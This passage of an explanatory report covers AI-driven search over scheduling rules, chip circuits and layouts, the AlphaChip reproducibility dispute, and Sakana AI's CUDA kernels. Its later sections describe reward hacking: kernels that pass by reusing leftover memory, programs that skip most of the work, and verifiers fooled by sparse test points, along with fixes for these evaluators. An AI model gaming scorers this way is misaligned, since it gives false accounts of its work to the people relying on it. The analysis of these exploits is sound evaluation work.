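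In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported a similar change to Spanner, Google's distributed database. Spanner stores new data in fresh files and later merges them, a process called compaction. Each merge writes the same data to disk again. AlphaEvolve refined the rules for compaction and cut the ratio of data written to disk to data sent for storage by 20%. If AlphaEvolve changed only which files to merge and when, a bad rule would waste disk writes but couldn't corrupt the data. The company also credits AlphaEvolve with ideas for compiler changes that cut the storage its software takes up by nearly 9%. The announcement doesn't describe any testing, rollout or means of reversing the changes. Ananda, Gupta and Grossman (2026), in *AI-PROPELLER*, used AlphaEvolve to evolve the rules by which a Google tool arranges the pieces of a compiled program.

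It also mentions better rules for cache replacement, found in two days instead of months. A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor, and the replacement policy decides what to throw out when it is full. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes such work in detail. The team used AlphaEvolve to write replacement policies inside ChampSim, a public processor simulator. After two days of search, the best policy raised the number of instructions completed per cycle by 5.3% over the previous best on recorded workloads from Google. All of these results come from simulation.

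An early result showing Policy12 beating Mockingjay, a leading human-designed policy, by 3% to 4% was not real. When the processor wrote data to the cache, Policy12 sometimes did not store it, which ChampSim does not support. The simulator had a check against this, but the compiler removes such checks when it builds the fast version, which the team needed because a single simulation could take 12 hours. The unstored writes then disappeared from the simulation. They took up no space in the cache and never had to travel to main memory, so the score went up. On a real machine, the program would have lost that data.

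The simulation could not reveal the loss because ChampSim replays a recorded list of memory accesses without computing any results. The team calls this a "simulator escape" and wants simulators closer to the actual hardware. Some policies also did well on runs of 100 million instructions but not on runs of a billion, so the team repeated the promising ones at full length. The models also sometimes ignored the limit on how much storage a policy could use, and people had to check the finished designs by hand. A data center simulator can have similar gaps, which is why Google's measurements on the real fleet matter so much.

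### When the workload changes

Held-out data can show that a rule works on jobs similar to those used in the search, but not that it will work on next year's jobs. Mockingjay, a policy for choosing what to discard from a processor's cache, outperformed other policies on SPEC 2006, a standard set of test programs. But on Google's recorded workloads, when the simulated processor also loaded data in advance, it ran 9.5% slower than the simple policy of discarding whatever was used least recently. *Agentic Architect* (2026) evolved a slightly better policy from Mockingjay, but reports that both degraded sharply on Google's workloads, so the new policy had inherited Mockingjay's weakness. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule also evolved from an older one, and outsiders don't know what weaknesses it may have inherited.

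Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, accept that rules will be specialized and propose generating a new one for each situation. To write each caching rule, their system scored candidates on a single recording of storage requests. Each rule matched or beat 14 standard policies on the recording used to create it. Across 105 recordings, the most widely useful rule beat all the standard policies on 48%, and the least widely useful did so on 14%.

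The same team had a model write 100 congestion-control rules for Linux, which set how fast a computer sends data over a network. The rules run inside the Linux kernel, which loads small programs of this type only if its verifier can establish that they are safe. The verifier accepted 63 at the first attempt and another 19 after the model was given the error messages. Missing checks for division by zero were among the most common faults. The accepted rules were safe to run, but on a test link they used between 23% and 98% of the available capacity.

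Some cells can also do worse even when the average improves. If 95% of equally large cells gained 1% and the other 5% lost 5%, the average gain would still be 0.7%. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, found this effect on recorded requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud. They had Claude Opus 5 write rules for deciding which requests to admit to a GPU with limited capacity, and compared them with first come, first served. When the search rewarded average improvement, the rules gained about 30% on average but did worse than first come, first served on 7.5% of the request streams. The rules turned away small requests to leave room for more valuable ones, which never came on short streams.

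To fix this, the team runs the old and new rules on the same workload and takes the difference in cost. The search then minimizes the average of the worst 5% of those differences. If that average shows an improvement, the overall average must too. The average of the worst 5% of gaps to the best possible schedule must also shrink, although nobody has to compute that schedule. This is because the new rule's gap is the old rule's gap plus the difference between the two rules, and the worst-5% average of a sum can't exceed the sum of the worst-5% averages.

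With this target, the gain on the GPU task fell to 12.3%, but fewer than 0.01% of streams got worse. The team tested the finished rules on about 28,000 new workloads per problem to obtain a guarantee with 99% confidence. The rules from all five searches passed on placing virtual machines on Azure's servers, a problem close to Borg's, but none of the five passed on an artificial version of the packing task. The guarantee holds only for workloads like those in the test, so the rules have to be tested again if the workload changes.

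*AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has a language model keep rewriting the scheduling code while the system serves users. The system monitors recent traffic, searches for a better policy in the background and installs it. In tests where load switched between steady and bursty, a fixed policy tuned for steady periods lost 40% of throughput and one tuned for bursts lost 35%. Rewriting the code continually lets the system adapt to changing workloads, but it leaves people little time to review each version. An engineer investigating an incident would also need to know which version was running at the time.

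### Staged rollout and the way back

Engineers usually limit the risk of a new rule by introducing it gradually. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical sequence for learned controllers. Engineers first test the controller on held-out data, stress-test it in a simulator and run replays in a detailed copy of the real system. In shadow mode, the new controller then only logs what it would have done while the old one keeps running the system. A canary deployment next gives the new controller a small part of the real work, and engineers deploy it fully only after they have tested monitoring and rollback.

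Shadow mode has limited value for a scheduler. Each placement changes which machines are free for the next job, so after a few thousand decisions the log no longer matches the state of the real data center. A canary suits Borg better because engineers can try a new rule in a few of its independent cells and compare the results with the rest. The trial would have to be long. Worah and Maas found that 88% of virtual machines last less than an hour but use only 2% of the resources, while the few that run for more than 30 days use 18%. A week-long canary would place huge numbers of short-lived machines but provide little evidence about the long-lived ones, which matter most for packing.

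Google has not published the stages by which it introduced AlphaEvolve's rule, what it monitored or what would have made it reverse the rollout. Worah and Maas do mention pilots before the fleet-wide rollout of their learned model. Companies can publish more detail, as *FastCI* (2026) shows. It sets out a four-stage rollout and the single configuration field that switches its system off. That system speeds up automated software tests and is not itself machine-generated.

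Other companies can now run such searches. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, announced AlphaEvolve's general release in July. Customers follow four steps, the last of which is to deploy the result directly into production. The steps include no canary or rollback, so each customer has to add its own. JetBrains, a maker of programming tools and an early user, said its engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

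Restoring Borg's old formula would be quick, since the new one is a few lines of code that store nothing, but the new formula's effects would take longer to disappear. In 2015 Borg did not move running jobs to other machines, apart from customers' virtual machines, so a badly packed machine would recover only as its jobs ended or Borg evicted them.

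## AI-designed circuits and layouts in Google's chips

Google could drop AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule by restoring a few lines of code, but it cannot change a chip's circuits after the chip is made. Software can at best work around a faulty circuit by switching it off or doing its work more slowly. In 1994 a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor divided some numbers wrongly, because a lookup table lacked five entries. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Intel offered free replacements and set aside $475 million to cover the cost. Designing a chip typically takes years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, a page by Sequoia Capital, which invests in AI chip design.

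Chip companies check designs much more thoroughly before manufacture than most software companies check code before release. Their tools can prove that a rewritten circuit still gives the same results. The tools are less useful for judging whether an AI system's layout is better than one from another method, and researchers have argued over that question since Google published the method now called AlphaChip.

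### A TPU circuit with fewer bits

Engineers describe circuits in Verilog, which looks like a programming language but represents hardware whose parts all work at the same time. A synthesis tool turns the Verilog into logic gates, tiny circuits that combine ones and zeros, and other tools then decide where the gates and wires go. Skilled engineers can spend months rewriting the Verilog to make a circuit smaller or reduce its power use.

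In 2025 Google DeepMind reported using AlphaEvolve to improve an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, which does most of the chip's AI arithmetic. Engineers had already optimized the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. The TPU's designers confirmed that the rewrite was correct, and Google included it in a TPU then under development.

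Synthesis tools later in the design process independently found the same saving, which is good evidence that the bits were unnecessary. It also means that the finished chip would probably have had the saving anyway. Google claims only that AlphaEvolve can make such improvements earlier, in the Verilog that engineers read. The same problem affects some benchmarks for AI-written Verilog. *EvolVE* (Hsin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a popular one because standard synthesis tools can easily optimize many of its small circuits.

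Google has not published either version of the circuit, the number of bits removed, or the size of the saving. The white paper requires the final proposal to pass "robust verification methods" but does not name them.

A year later, in May 2026, Google DeepMind quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon of Google's next-generation TPUs. The announcement does not identify the circuit. Dean may have meant the 2025 one, although "counterintuitive" is an odd word for a simple change that synthesis tools also found. The announcement also does not describe any verification, so outsiders don't know who checked the circuit. Google very probably checked it with its usual tools, since a mistake would be expensive.

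### How equivalence checking works

Engineers have a standard method for this kind of change. Suppose a circuit multiplies two 4-bit numbers and has nine output wires, one for each bit of the answer. Each input is at most 15, so the product is at most 225. Eight bits can hold any number up to 255, so the ninth bit, which is worth 256, is always 0. An AI system proposes a version without it. An equivalence checker then compares the two circuits as follows:

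1. It connects both circuits to the same inputs, so that they always multiply the same two numbers.
2. It joins each pair of matching outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 if its two inputs differ. The new circuit has no ninth output, so the checker compares the old one with a constant 0.
3. It combines all the XOR results with an OR gate, which gives 1 if any of them is 1. The final wire is therefore 1 exactly when the circuits disagree. Engineers call the joined circuit a miter.
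4. It translates the miter into a logical formula and uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to look for any input that sets the final wire to 1.

When the new circuit drops only the ninth bit, the solver reports that no input makes the two circuits differ, which proves them equivalent. If the new circuit also drops the eighth bit, worth 128, the solver finds a counterexample such as 12 × 11. The product is 132, or 10000100 in binary, and without its leading 1 it becomes 4. An engineer can confirm the failure by feeding 12 and 11 to both circuits.

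Only 32 of the 256 possible pairs have a product of 128 or more, so the faulty circuit gives the right answer for seven of every eight pairs. It would pass ten random tests about 26% of the time, and it would always pass any set of tests that used only numbers up to 11, because the largest product would be 11 × 11 = 121.

Trying all 256 pairs would work here too, but a solver can handle much larger circuits because it rules out many inputs at once. For example, if the first number is 7 or less, the product is at most 105 and the eighth bit must be 0. This eliminates half of all pairs. A solver reasons about individual wires instead of products, but it saves work similarly. When it finds that a few wire values lead to a contradiction, it skips every input that would produce them.

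The engineer does not have to trust the solver either, because modern solvers can output a proof that a much smaller program checks. The engineer still has to trust that program, the tool that translated the Verilog into a formula, the original circuit and the computer that runs the check.

Multipliers are difficult for this method. If two of them add up their intermediate results in different orders, they may have few internal values in common, and the solver may not finish in a reasonable time even for numbers of moderate size. If the circuits are nearly identical, the checker can prove that their matching internal wires agree, one after another, until only a small problem remains. Removing a bit that is always zero is therefore easy to check, but a counterintuitive redesign could be hard, so it would be useful to know how Google verified the 2026 circuit. Engineers have other options for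 hard cases, such as splitting the circuit into smaller parts or using algebra.

A bit may also be unnecessary only because of what surrounds the circuit. If the rest of the chip never sends this multiplier a number above 11, the eighth bit can be removed. A checker that examines the multiplier alone will still report 12 × 11 as an error, so the engineer has to exclude inputs above 11 from the check. The proof then holds only while the inputs stay at 11 or below, and a later change to the circuit that supplies them could make the multiplier give wrong results. The shortcut in Gorantala and colleagues' encryption program depended on its inputs in the same way. Google has not said which kind of unnecessary bit AlphaEvolve removed. Since the synthesis tools found the saving too, the reason was probably visible in nearby logic.

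### What an equivalence proof can't show

Equivalence checking uses a reference design as the specification, so if the old multiplier mishandles a certain input, a new one that passes the check will make the same mistake. Hsin and colleagues found this kind of problem in VerilogEval v2, a standard benchmark for AI-written hardware, where there were inconsistencies between the problem descriptions and the reference designs. They wrote a corrected version.

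The method also does not check timing, because the miter compares outputs after the signals have settled. In a chip whose clock ticks one billion times a second, a signal has one nanosecond to get from one storage point to the next. If the new circuit takes 1.1 nanoseconds, the chip may store the old value and compute the wrong answer, even though the logic is correct. Two equivalent circuits can also use very different amounts of power. Chip designers estimate timing and power with separate tools.

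Checking one block also cannot reveal logic added elsewhere on the chip. An attacker, a careless engineer or a model trained on poisoned code could add circuitry that reads the multiplier's result and passes it to another part of the chip without changing any of the outputs being compared. Comparing the whole chip with a reference gives better protection, provided the reference doesn't contain the same addition.

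A proof of equivalence does not show where a circuit came from, because a copied circuit can also be correct. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI's chipmaking frontier may face patent infringement hurdles*, reports an expert's warning that AI could spread a copied design or an infringed patent to thousands of chips unnoticed. A generation record would help a company investigate a claim of copying or infringement, but the company may already have made the chips by then.

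Tests remain useful when there is no reference design to match. Hsin and colleagues' EvolVE system searches for Verilog much as AlphaEvolve searches for programs, and it runs each candidate on a testbench, a set of simulated inputs with expected outputs. When the goal is a better circuit, a candidate that fails any test receives a large penalty. Among the rest, a smaller product of area and delay earns a better score. On problems taken mostly from a Taiwanese chip design contest, the best designs reduced a combined measure of power, delay and area by 17% on average compared with contest participants' designs, and by 66% on a data compression problem.

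Such a search favors designs that leave things out. The multiplier without its eighth bit is smaller than the correct one, so it would score higher if the tests used only small numbers. Ordinary equivalence checking would catch this fault, but it would also reject a good redesign that delivers the right answer a clock cycle earlier or later than the reference. Comparing designs with different timing needs a more complicated form of the check.

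### How AlphaChip arranges a chip

AlphaChip changes where the parts of a chip go but not what they compute. A section of a chip contains large ready-made blocks called macros, many of which are memories, and up to millions of small cells of a few gates each. The macros' positions affect wire length, and longer wires make a chip slower and use more power.

Like AlphaDev, AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning on a task framed as a game. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip starts from an empty grid, places one component at a time and receives a reward at the end. Before working on a new chip, it trains on blocks from older ones, a step called pre-training.

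Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe how AlphaChip calculates its reward. Fully wiring every trial layout would take too long, so AlphaChip minimizes an estimate called the proxy cost. In the settings that Google's engineers recommended to the group, the proxy cost is the estimated wire length, plus half the estimated crowding among the components, plus half the estimated crowding among the wires.

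Standard tools can confirm that a finished layout is valid by checking that the wires are far enough apart to manufacture, the connections match the circuit and signals arrive in time. Cheng and colleagues completed the wiring for layouts from AlphaChip, other programs and human experts. All passed the manufacturing checks except those for one design in one process, where every method's layouts had the same kind of spacing errors. As with the scheduling rule, trusted tools catch invalid results, and a poor layout mostly makes the chip slower or increases its power use. The dispute is over whether AlphaChip produces better layouts than other methods.

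### The Nature paper and its critics

Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published the method in *Nature* in June 2021. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts in power, performance and area. It also beat the academic program RePlAce and simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout, keeps improvements, and accepts some bad changes early to avoid getting stuck. The six hours did not include 48 hours of pre-training on 20 blocks. Most of the evidence came from confidential TPU blocks, so outsiders could not repeat the main comparison.

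"Stronger Baselines", a 2022 paper by a group of Google engineers, claimed that properly built simulated annealing beat the new method. A Google committee refused to approve the paper, concluding that the experiments did not support the claims. Google then dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, who had drafted the analysis. He sued, alleging that Google had retaliated against him and that subordinates of Jeff Dean, the *Nature* paper's senior author, had chaired the committee. A court let the case go ahead.

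Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) give the other side in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They write that they gave the committee one-line scripts that produced much better results for their method than the engineers had reported. They also quote a Google investigator's declaration that the whistleblower suspected fraud but admitted to having no evidence.

Google released code for the method in January 2022, but supplied two parts only in a form that people can't read. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, worked out what those parts did and tested the method on designs that outsiders could obtain. In March 2023 Kahng told a conference that the method did not perform as claimed, Communications of the ACM reported. Kahng had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written the article that introduced it to readers. He also had a stake in the comparison as the senior author of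 RePlAce.

In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, first posted in 2023, chip design researcher Igor Markov combined the San Diego results with those in "Stronger Baselines". He argued that the *Nature* paper withheld essential steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. He also accused it of misreporting and selective comparisons. Goldie and colleagues deny this and say he gave no evidence. They also point out that Markov did not disclose that he was an author of "Stronger Baselines" or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing design software.

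In September 2023, *Nature* attached a note to the paper telling readers it was investigating, and Kahng retracted his introductory article that month. A year later the journal removed the note and published an addendum that described the method in more detail, including its use of initial positions for the small cells. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor who wrote to them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". The journal did not publicly explain its reasons. The decision counts in the paper's favor, but it does not let outsiders repeat the experiments.

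### Google's objections and a second test

Goldie and colleagues argue that Kahng's group tested a severely weakened version of AlphaChip. They say the group did not pre-train it, used 26 processes instead of 512 to collect training experience, used 8 GPUs instead of 16, and stopped some of the training too early. They compare testing it without pre-training to judging a Go program that has never seen a game. The test designs also used 45- and 12-nanometer manufacturing technology, while Google's blocks used technology below 7 nanometers, where wiring problems are different. They add that the group did not supply all the files needed to repeat its tests, despite more than ten requests.

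The group responded to these points in an updated assessment, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They used 256 collecting processes, twice the training length that Google's instructions suggested, and the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024. They kept 8 GPUs because Google's researchers had recommended that setup. On Ariane, a processor that is the only test block Google has made public, they got a proxy cost of 0.761, against 0.787 in Google's published run, which suggests that they were running AlphaChip properly. They also added designs in 7-nanometer technology and published their data and scripts.

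One of the new tests was MemPool Group, a design with 324 macros, in an academic 7-nanometer process:

| Method | Proxy cost | Total wire length | Total signal lateness | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 1.063 | 27.2 m | 629 ns | 113 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 1.139 | 26.9 m | 941 ns | 10 hours |
| RePlAce | 1.593 | 26.2 m | 820 ns | 36 minutes |
| Cadence's commercial program | 1.541 | 23.3 m | 225 ns | 65 minutes |
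| Human experts | 1.614 | 24.6 m | 193 ns | under 12 hours |

Lower is better in every column. Lateness is the total delay of signals that miss their deadline. AlphaChip has the lowest proxy cost, the number it is designed to minimize, but the longest wires. The human layout has the least lateness despite having the highest proxy cost.

Other measurements also suggest that the proxy is a poor guide. Cheng and colleagues completed 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane and compared them in pairs. The layout with the lower proxy cost had shorter wires about 70% of the time, but a better worst-case delay only about 53% of the time. Goldie and colleagues had already objected to a similar analysis in the Cheng group's first study, which used one old technology and excluded most of the results. They also argue that a weak proxy can still be useful. Language models, for instance, learn by predicting the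 next word, which is only loosely related to what people want from them.

Across nine combinations of design and manufacturing technology, Cadence's program produced the shortest wires in eight. Simulated annealing produced shorter wires than Google's pre-trained AlphaChip in seven, but AlphaChip had less total lateness than annealing in most cases. The results support Google's view that pre-training matters. On a version of Ariane enlarged to 532 macros, AlphaChip failed when it started from scratch but succeeded with Google's pre-trained model, although annealing still produced a better layout. On the normal Ariane, however, pre-training did not save the time Google had reported.

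The two methods also differ in how easily others can repeat a result. The group's annealing program gives exactly the same layout every time from the same random seed, and outside researchers have reproduced its results. AlphaChip can succeed in one run and fail in the next, even with the same seed, data and machine, so a company that used it would have to save the layout itself, as it would with machine-written code.

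Some objections remain after the updated tests. Google now recommends a newer program, DREAMPlace, for positioning the small cells, but the group left it out of the main comparison because the aim was to evaluate the 2021 method. The group ran some tests with DREAMPlace and put the results online, but reviewers advised against including them in the journal article. Public designs may also differ from TPU blocks in ways that favor the other programs. AlphaChip may do best on blocks that closely resemble the earlier TPU blocks it was trained on.

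Google's own evidence comes from a 2020 study of 20 TPU blocks. Engineers ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts then reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts did. Goldie and colleagues write that license terms prevent them from publishing comparisons with the commercial programs, so readers can't tell which programs AlphaChip beat.

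Goldie and colleagues also list 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in Trillium, the sixth, as well as 7 in Google's Axion processors. The chip designer MediaTek has extended the method for its own products. Goldie and colleagues reject Markov's suggestion that Google accepted inferior layouts to support its research, because TPUs are a multibillion-dollar project and the TPU team took a long time to trust the method. Their argument is reasonable, and repeated use does show that the layouts were good enough for demanding engineers, but it doesn't show how well a well-tuned conventional program would have laid out the same blocks, which is what the critics asked.

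### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Goldie and colleagues say that a second Google team reproduced the *Nature* results before the code's release. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by anyone outside Google. In a 2024 report in Communications of the ACM, Patrick Madden, a researcher who works on chip placement, suggested that Google run the public benchmarks itself. Google has published results for Ariane and, in a follow-up paper, for a set of designs from a 2015 contest, but no full comparison on the designs that Kahng's group assembled. By 2026 the publisher of Markov's article had added a notice that it was investigating the article's content and disclosures.

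Goldie and Mirhoseini left to found Ricursive Intelligence in late 2025. The company has raised $335 million, most of it in a round that valued it at $4 billion, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). It plans to arrange a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into dozens of blocks, as conventional methods do, and Goldie has talked of designing a chip in a week. As an example of what AI can discover, the founders cite AlphaChip's doughnut-shaped arrangement of components, which surprised engineers before it proved to work better. Thomas Andersen, a vice president at Ricursive's competitor Synopsys, said in 2026 that attempts to use reinforcement learning for the central problems of chip design had not "really panned out".

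## GPU code that passed a faulty evaluator

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced large speedups for GPU code, but its evaluator sometimes accepted programs that did no work. Within four days Sakana apologized and promised to revise the results. This was a cruder problem than the one in the AlphaChip dispute, which was about whether a score measured the right thing.

### What Sakana announced

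Most AI models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Researchers usually write their models in PyTorch, a Python library that calls a ready-made GPU routine, or kernel, for each operation. Writing custom kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, can often make a model faster, but few people have the skill.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described a system in which a language model first translated each PyTorch operation into a CUDA kernel. The system then ran ten rounds of search, generating four new kernels in each. An evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed both. In each round, the system showed the models up to five earlier kernels that had passed, ordered from slowest to fastest. Each finished kernel cost about $15 in model fees.

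The team ran the system on KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks. The system's kernels matched or beat PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks. Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company also claimed to run common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster. One highlighted kernel had a speedup of 112 times.

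### A test that a do-nothing program passes

Suppose the task is to square the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the evaluator works like this:

1. It runs the trusted PyTorch version, which writes 1, 4, 9, 16 into a block of GPU memory.
2. It copies the answer to the computer's main memory and releases the block.
3. The candidate kernel requests a block of the same size for its own output. PyTorch supplies the block it has just released, without clearing it, because clearing takes time.
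4. The kernel does nothing and returns the block.
5. The evaluator compares the block with its saved copy, finds the same four numbers and records a correct answer in almost no time.

Filling the block with −1 before step 3 repairs the test, because a do-nothing kernel then returns four −1s and fails. Running the candidate before the trusted version would also work.

*KernelBench v0.1*, a later version of the benchmark by its makers at Stanford Scaling Intelligence, lists this exploit among those they have seen. Other models wrote a CUDA kernel but never called it, or ran the calculation in one queue of GPU work while the evaluator timed another. Any of these can happen without the model trying to cheat. For example, a kernel that fails to write its output because of an ordinary bug also passes the faulty test and appears extremely fast.

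### Four days in February

METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, had encountered the same flaw before Sakana's announcement. Its *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (February 14, 2025) describes a result that was "way too fast". After inspecting solutions by hand, METR's researchers concluded that the kernel had probably received the memory that still held the reference answer. They threw out that result, along with 17 solutions that they could not time properly. They also dropped 45 of the 250 tasks, for reasons such as the output barely depending on the input.

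Sakana's team cited METR's work but kept all 250 tasks, so that others could compare the results directly with earlier ones. They wrote that they had checked their top kernels for accuracy and for trivial code.

Sakana had also published more than 17,000 kernels that its evaluator accepted, so anyone with a suitable GPU could run them. One user on X measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a speedup. Sakana credited another tester, who posts as main_horse, with helping to identify the exploit.

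The company's first correction said the problem occurred in "a small percentage of cases". By February 24 its statement, which Halfacree quotes, said "a number of cases" and added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. On the same day the newsletter Import AI (2025) wrote that the system had in effect graded its own work. David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that preliminary new results were "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That means kernels between 1.1 and 2 times as fast, instead of 10 to 100 times.

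### Tasks with a constant answer

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September. They ran a new version of the system on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they left out the flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49. Their list of flawed tasks has nearly 90 entries, including all four of the multi-step operations that the first paper had highlighted.

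Some kernels on these tasks give correct answers, so a better correctness test would not have removed them. One ran 123 times as fast as PyTorch. Its task ends by applying softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, and then a fixed formula. The list has only one number, whose share is always 1, so the right answer is the same for every input. The kernel contains long loops that compute the earlier steps, but it never uses their result and writes the constant instead. It would pass an equivalence check, because the fault is in the task.

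Other tasks had inefficient baselines. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix only requires scaling each row by one number, because every entry off the diagonal is zero. A generated kernel did this and ran 51 times as fast as the PyTorch version, which did not use the shortcut. The kernel is sensible code, but any competent programmer would have done the same.

A few false speedups can dominate an average. If nine of ten tasks have a speedup of 1.5 and one has a false speedup of 100, the average is 11.35 but the median is 1.5. Sakana's original median was therefore much less misleading than its headline figures.

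### Why a search finds the flaw

Suppose one generated kernel in 100 has a bug that makes it do nothing but still passes the faulty test. A developer who asks for a single kernel will probably never see the bug. But Sakana's search generated 40 kernels for each task, and the chance that at least one of 40 has the bug is 33%. For the 300 attempts per task that METR gave most models, the chance is 95%. A search for the fastest kernel will then select the broken one, because no working kernel can be faster than one that does nothing.

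Later candidates also build on earlier high-scoring ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with a score inflated by an exploit can be chosen as a parent so often that the exploit spreads and further searching becomes pointless.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) examined 600 logged runs of three search systems working on five tasks with the same model. The scorers for three of the five tasks accepted programs that skipped most of the work. One task asks for a fast schedule for 300 database transactions. In the worst run on that task, the 69 best programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got the exploit's score.

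The best program on that task scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, yet it scored five times as high as the baseline, which was the best result from asking the model for fresh programs without evolution. When the team counted only complete schedules, that search system's advantage over the baseline fell from 5.06 times to 1.02. All 40 of another system's winners on this task scheduled every transaction. The team found no exploits on the two mathematical tasks, where the scorers checked the output properly.

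Similar reports come from other searches. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a model asked to balance work across the parts, called experts, of a large AI model got a high balance score by giving 97% of the experts no weight. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. The evaluator didn't check how many entries a program kept, so a program could ignore the memory limit. The team added the check and reran the evaluation. After finding a second exploit later, they discarded the final program and reported an earlier one. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* reports a growing number of such cases on GSO, a benchmark for speeding up real software, even though its tasks are realistic and solvable.

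### Leaks in mathematical verifiers

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which covers 67 problems tried with AlphaEvolve, also describes a "cheating phenomenon". It attributes some of the cheating to verifiers that tested a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold at infinitely many. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x − 0.2)(x − 0.3) passes because it is zero at 0.2 and 0.3 and positive at the other test points, but it equals −0.0025 at 0.25. Testing more points would catch this function, but a search could then find one that dips below zero in a smaller gap.

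A verifier can rule out negative values between test points by using a limit on the function's slope. Between 0 and 1, this function's slope stays between -1.5 and 1.5, and no point is more than 0.05 from a test point. The function therefore can't fall more than 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075 below its value at the nearest test point. If the verifier requires a value above 0.075 at every test point, any function with this slope limit that passes is positive everywhere in that range. This function fails at the test point 0.2. The stricter test also rejects some valid functions, such as any that touches zero. The verifier must calculate the slope limit itself, because a candidate program could supply a false one.

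For one group of problems, the mathematicians backed up the evaluator's scores with proofs. AlphaEvolve had built small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, with coordinates drawn from a finite number system. The mathematicians used Deep Think, another Google system, to derive a formula for the size of these sets, and compared it with the sizes they had computed for several cases. In one instance, a third system turned the argument into a machine-checked proof. In four dimensions the proof was too difficult for that system, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

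### Hardening an evaluator

KernelBench originally accepted an output if every number was within 0.01 of its correct value. A softmax over 10,000 numbers produces outputs that average 0.0001, so a program that returned only zeros could pass. Lange and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.00001 in their revised evaluator, which would reject the zeros. They also test each kernel with several input sizes and starting conditions.

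An evaluator can also prevent some false passes by controlling the important settings itself. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes an evaluator for a contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible. The candidate may change any part of the training program, but when it runs, the evaluator substitutes its own training data, test data and error formula. Otherwise a program could appear more accurate by redefining an error. The best program under these rules finished in 172.7 seconds, compared with the previous record of 175.2 seconds.

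Limiting what the model may edit also helps. In *Let the Barbarians In*, exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could only make small edits. But the limits have to be enforced. In the memory search, markers in the code showed which part the model could change, but the search software did not enforce them and its standard prompt did not mention them.

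Some checks don't require knowing how the code works. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 GPU can do at most 990 trillion of these per second in the number format used, so the multiplication takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Stanford Scaling Intelligence advises users to reject any kernel that appears to beat this limit. The check catches the do-nothing kernel, but not one that skips half the work and still takes longer than the minimum.

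A second language model can check each candidate for exploits, as in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, where this check happens before a program can become a parent. Sakana's revised system also uses language models, to filter out bad kernels before the slower tests on real GPUs. On small balanced sets of 30 kernels, where guessing would be right half the time, the models were right 82% of the time about compilation errors, 80% about memory errors and 73% about wrong numerical results. The filtering saves GPU time but is too unreliable to replace the tests.

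### What an auditor needs

Checking results like Sakana's requires the evaluator's exact code and version, because the same kernel can pass the original KernelBench and fail the later one. The first paper's list of released material included the kernels, the PyTorch versions, timing data, error messages and speedup scores, but not Sakana's evaluator. KernelBench's own tests were public. With the revision, Sakana published its new evaluator and identified the exact version of KernelBench it had analyzed.

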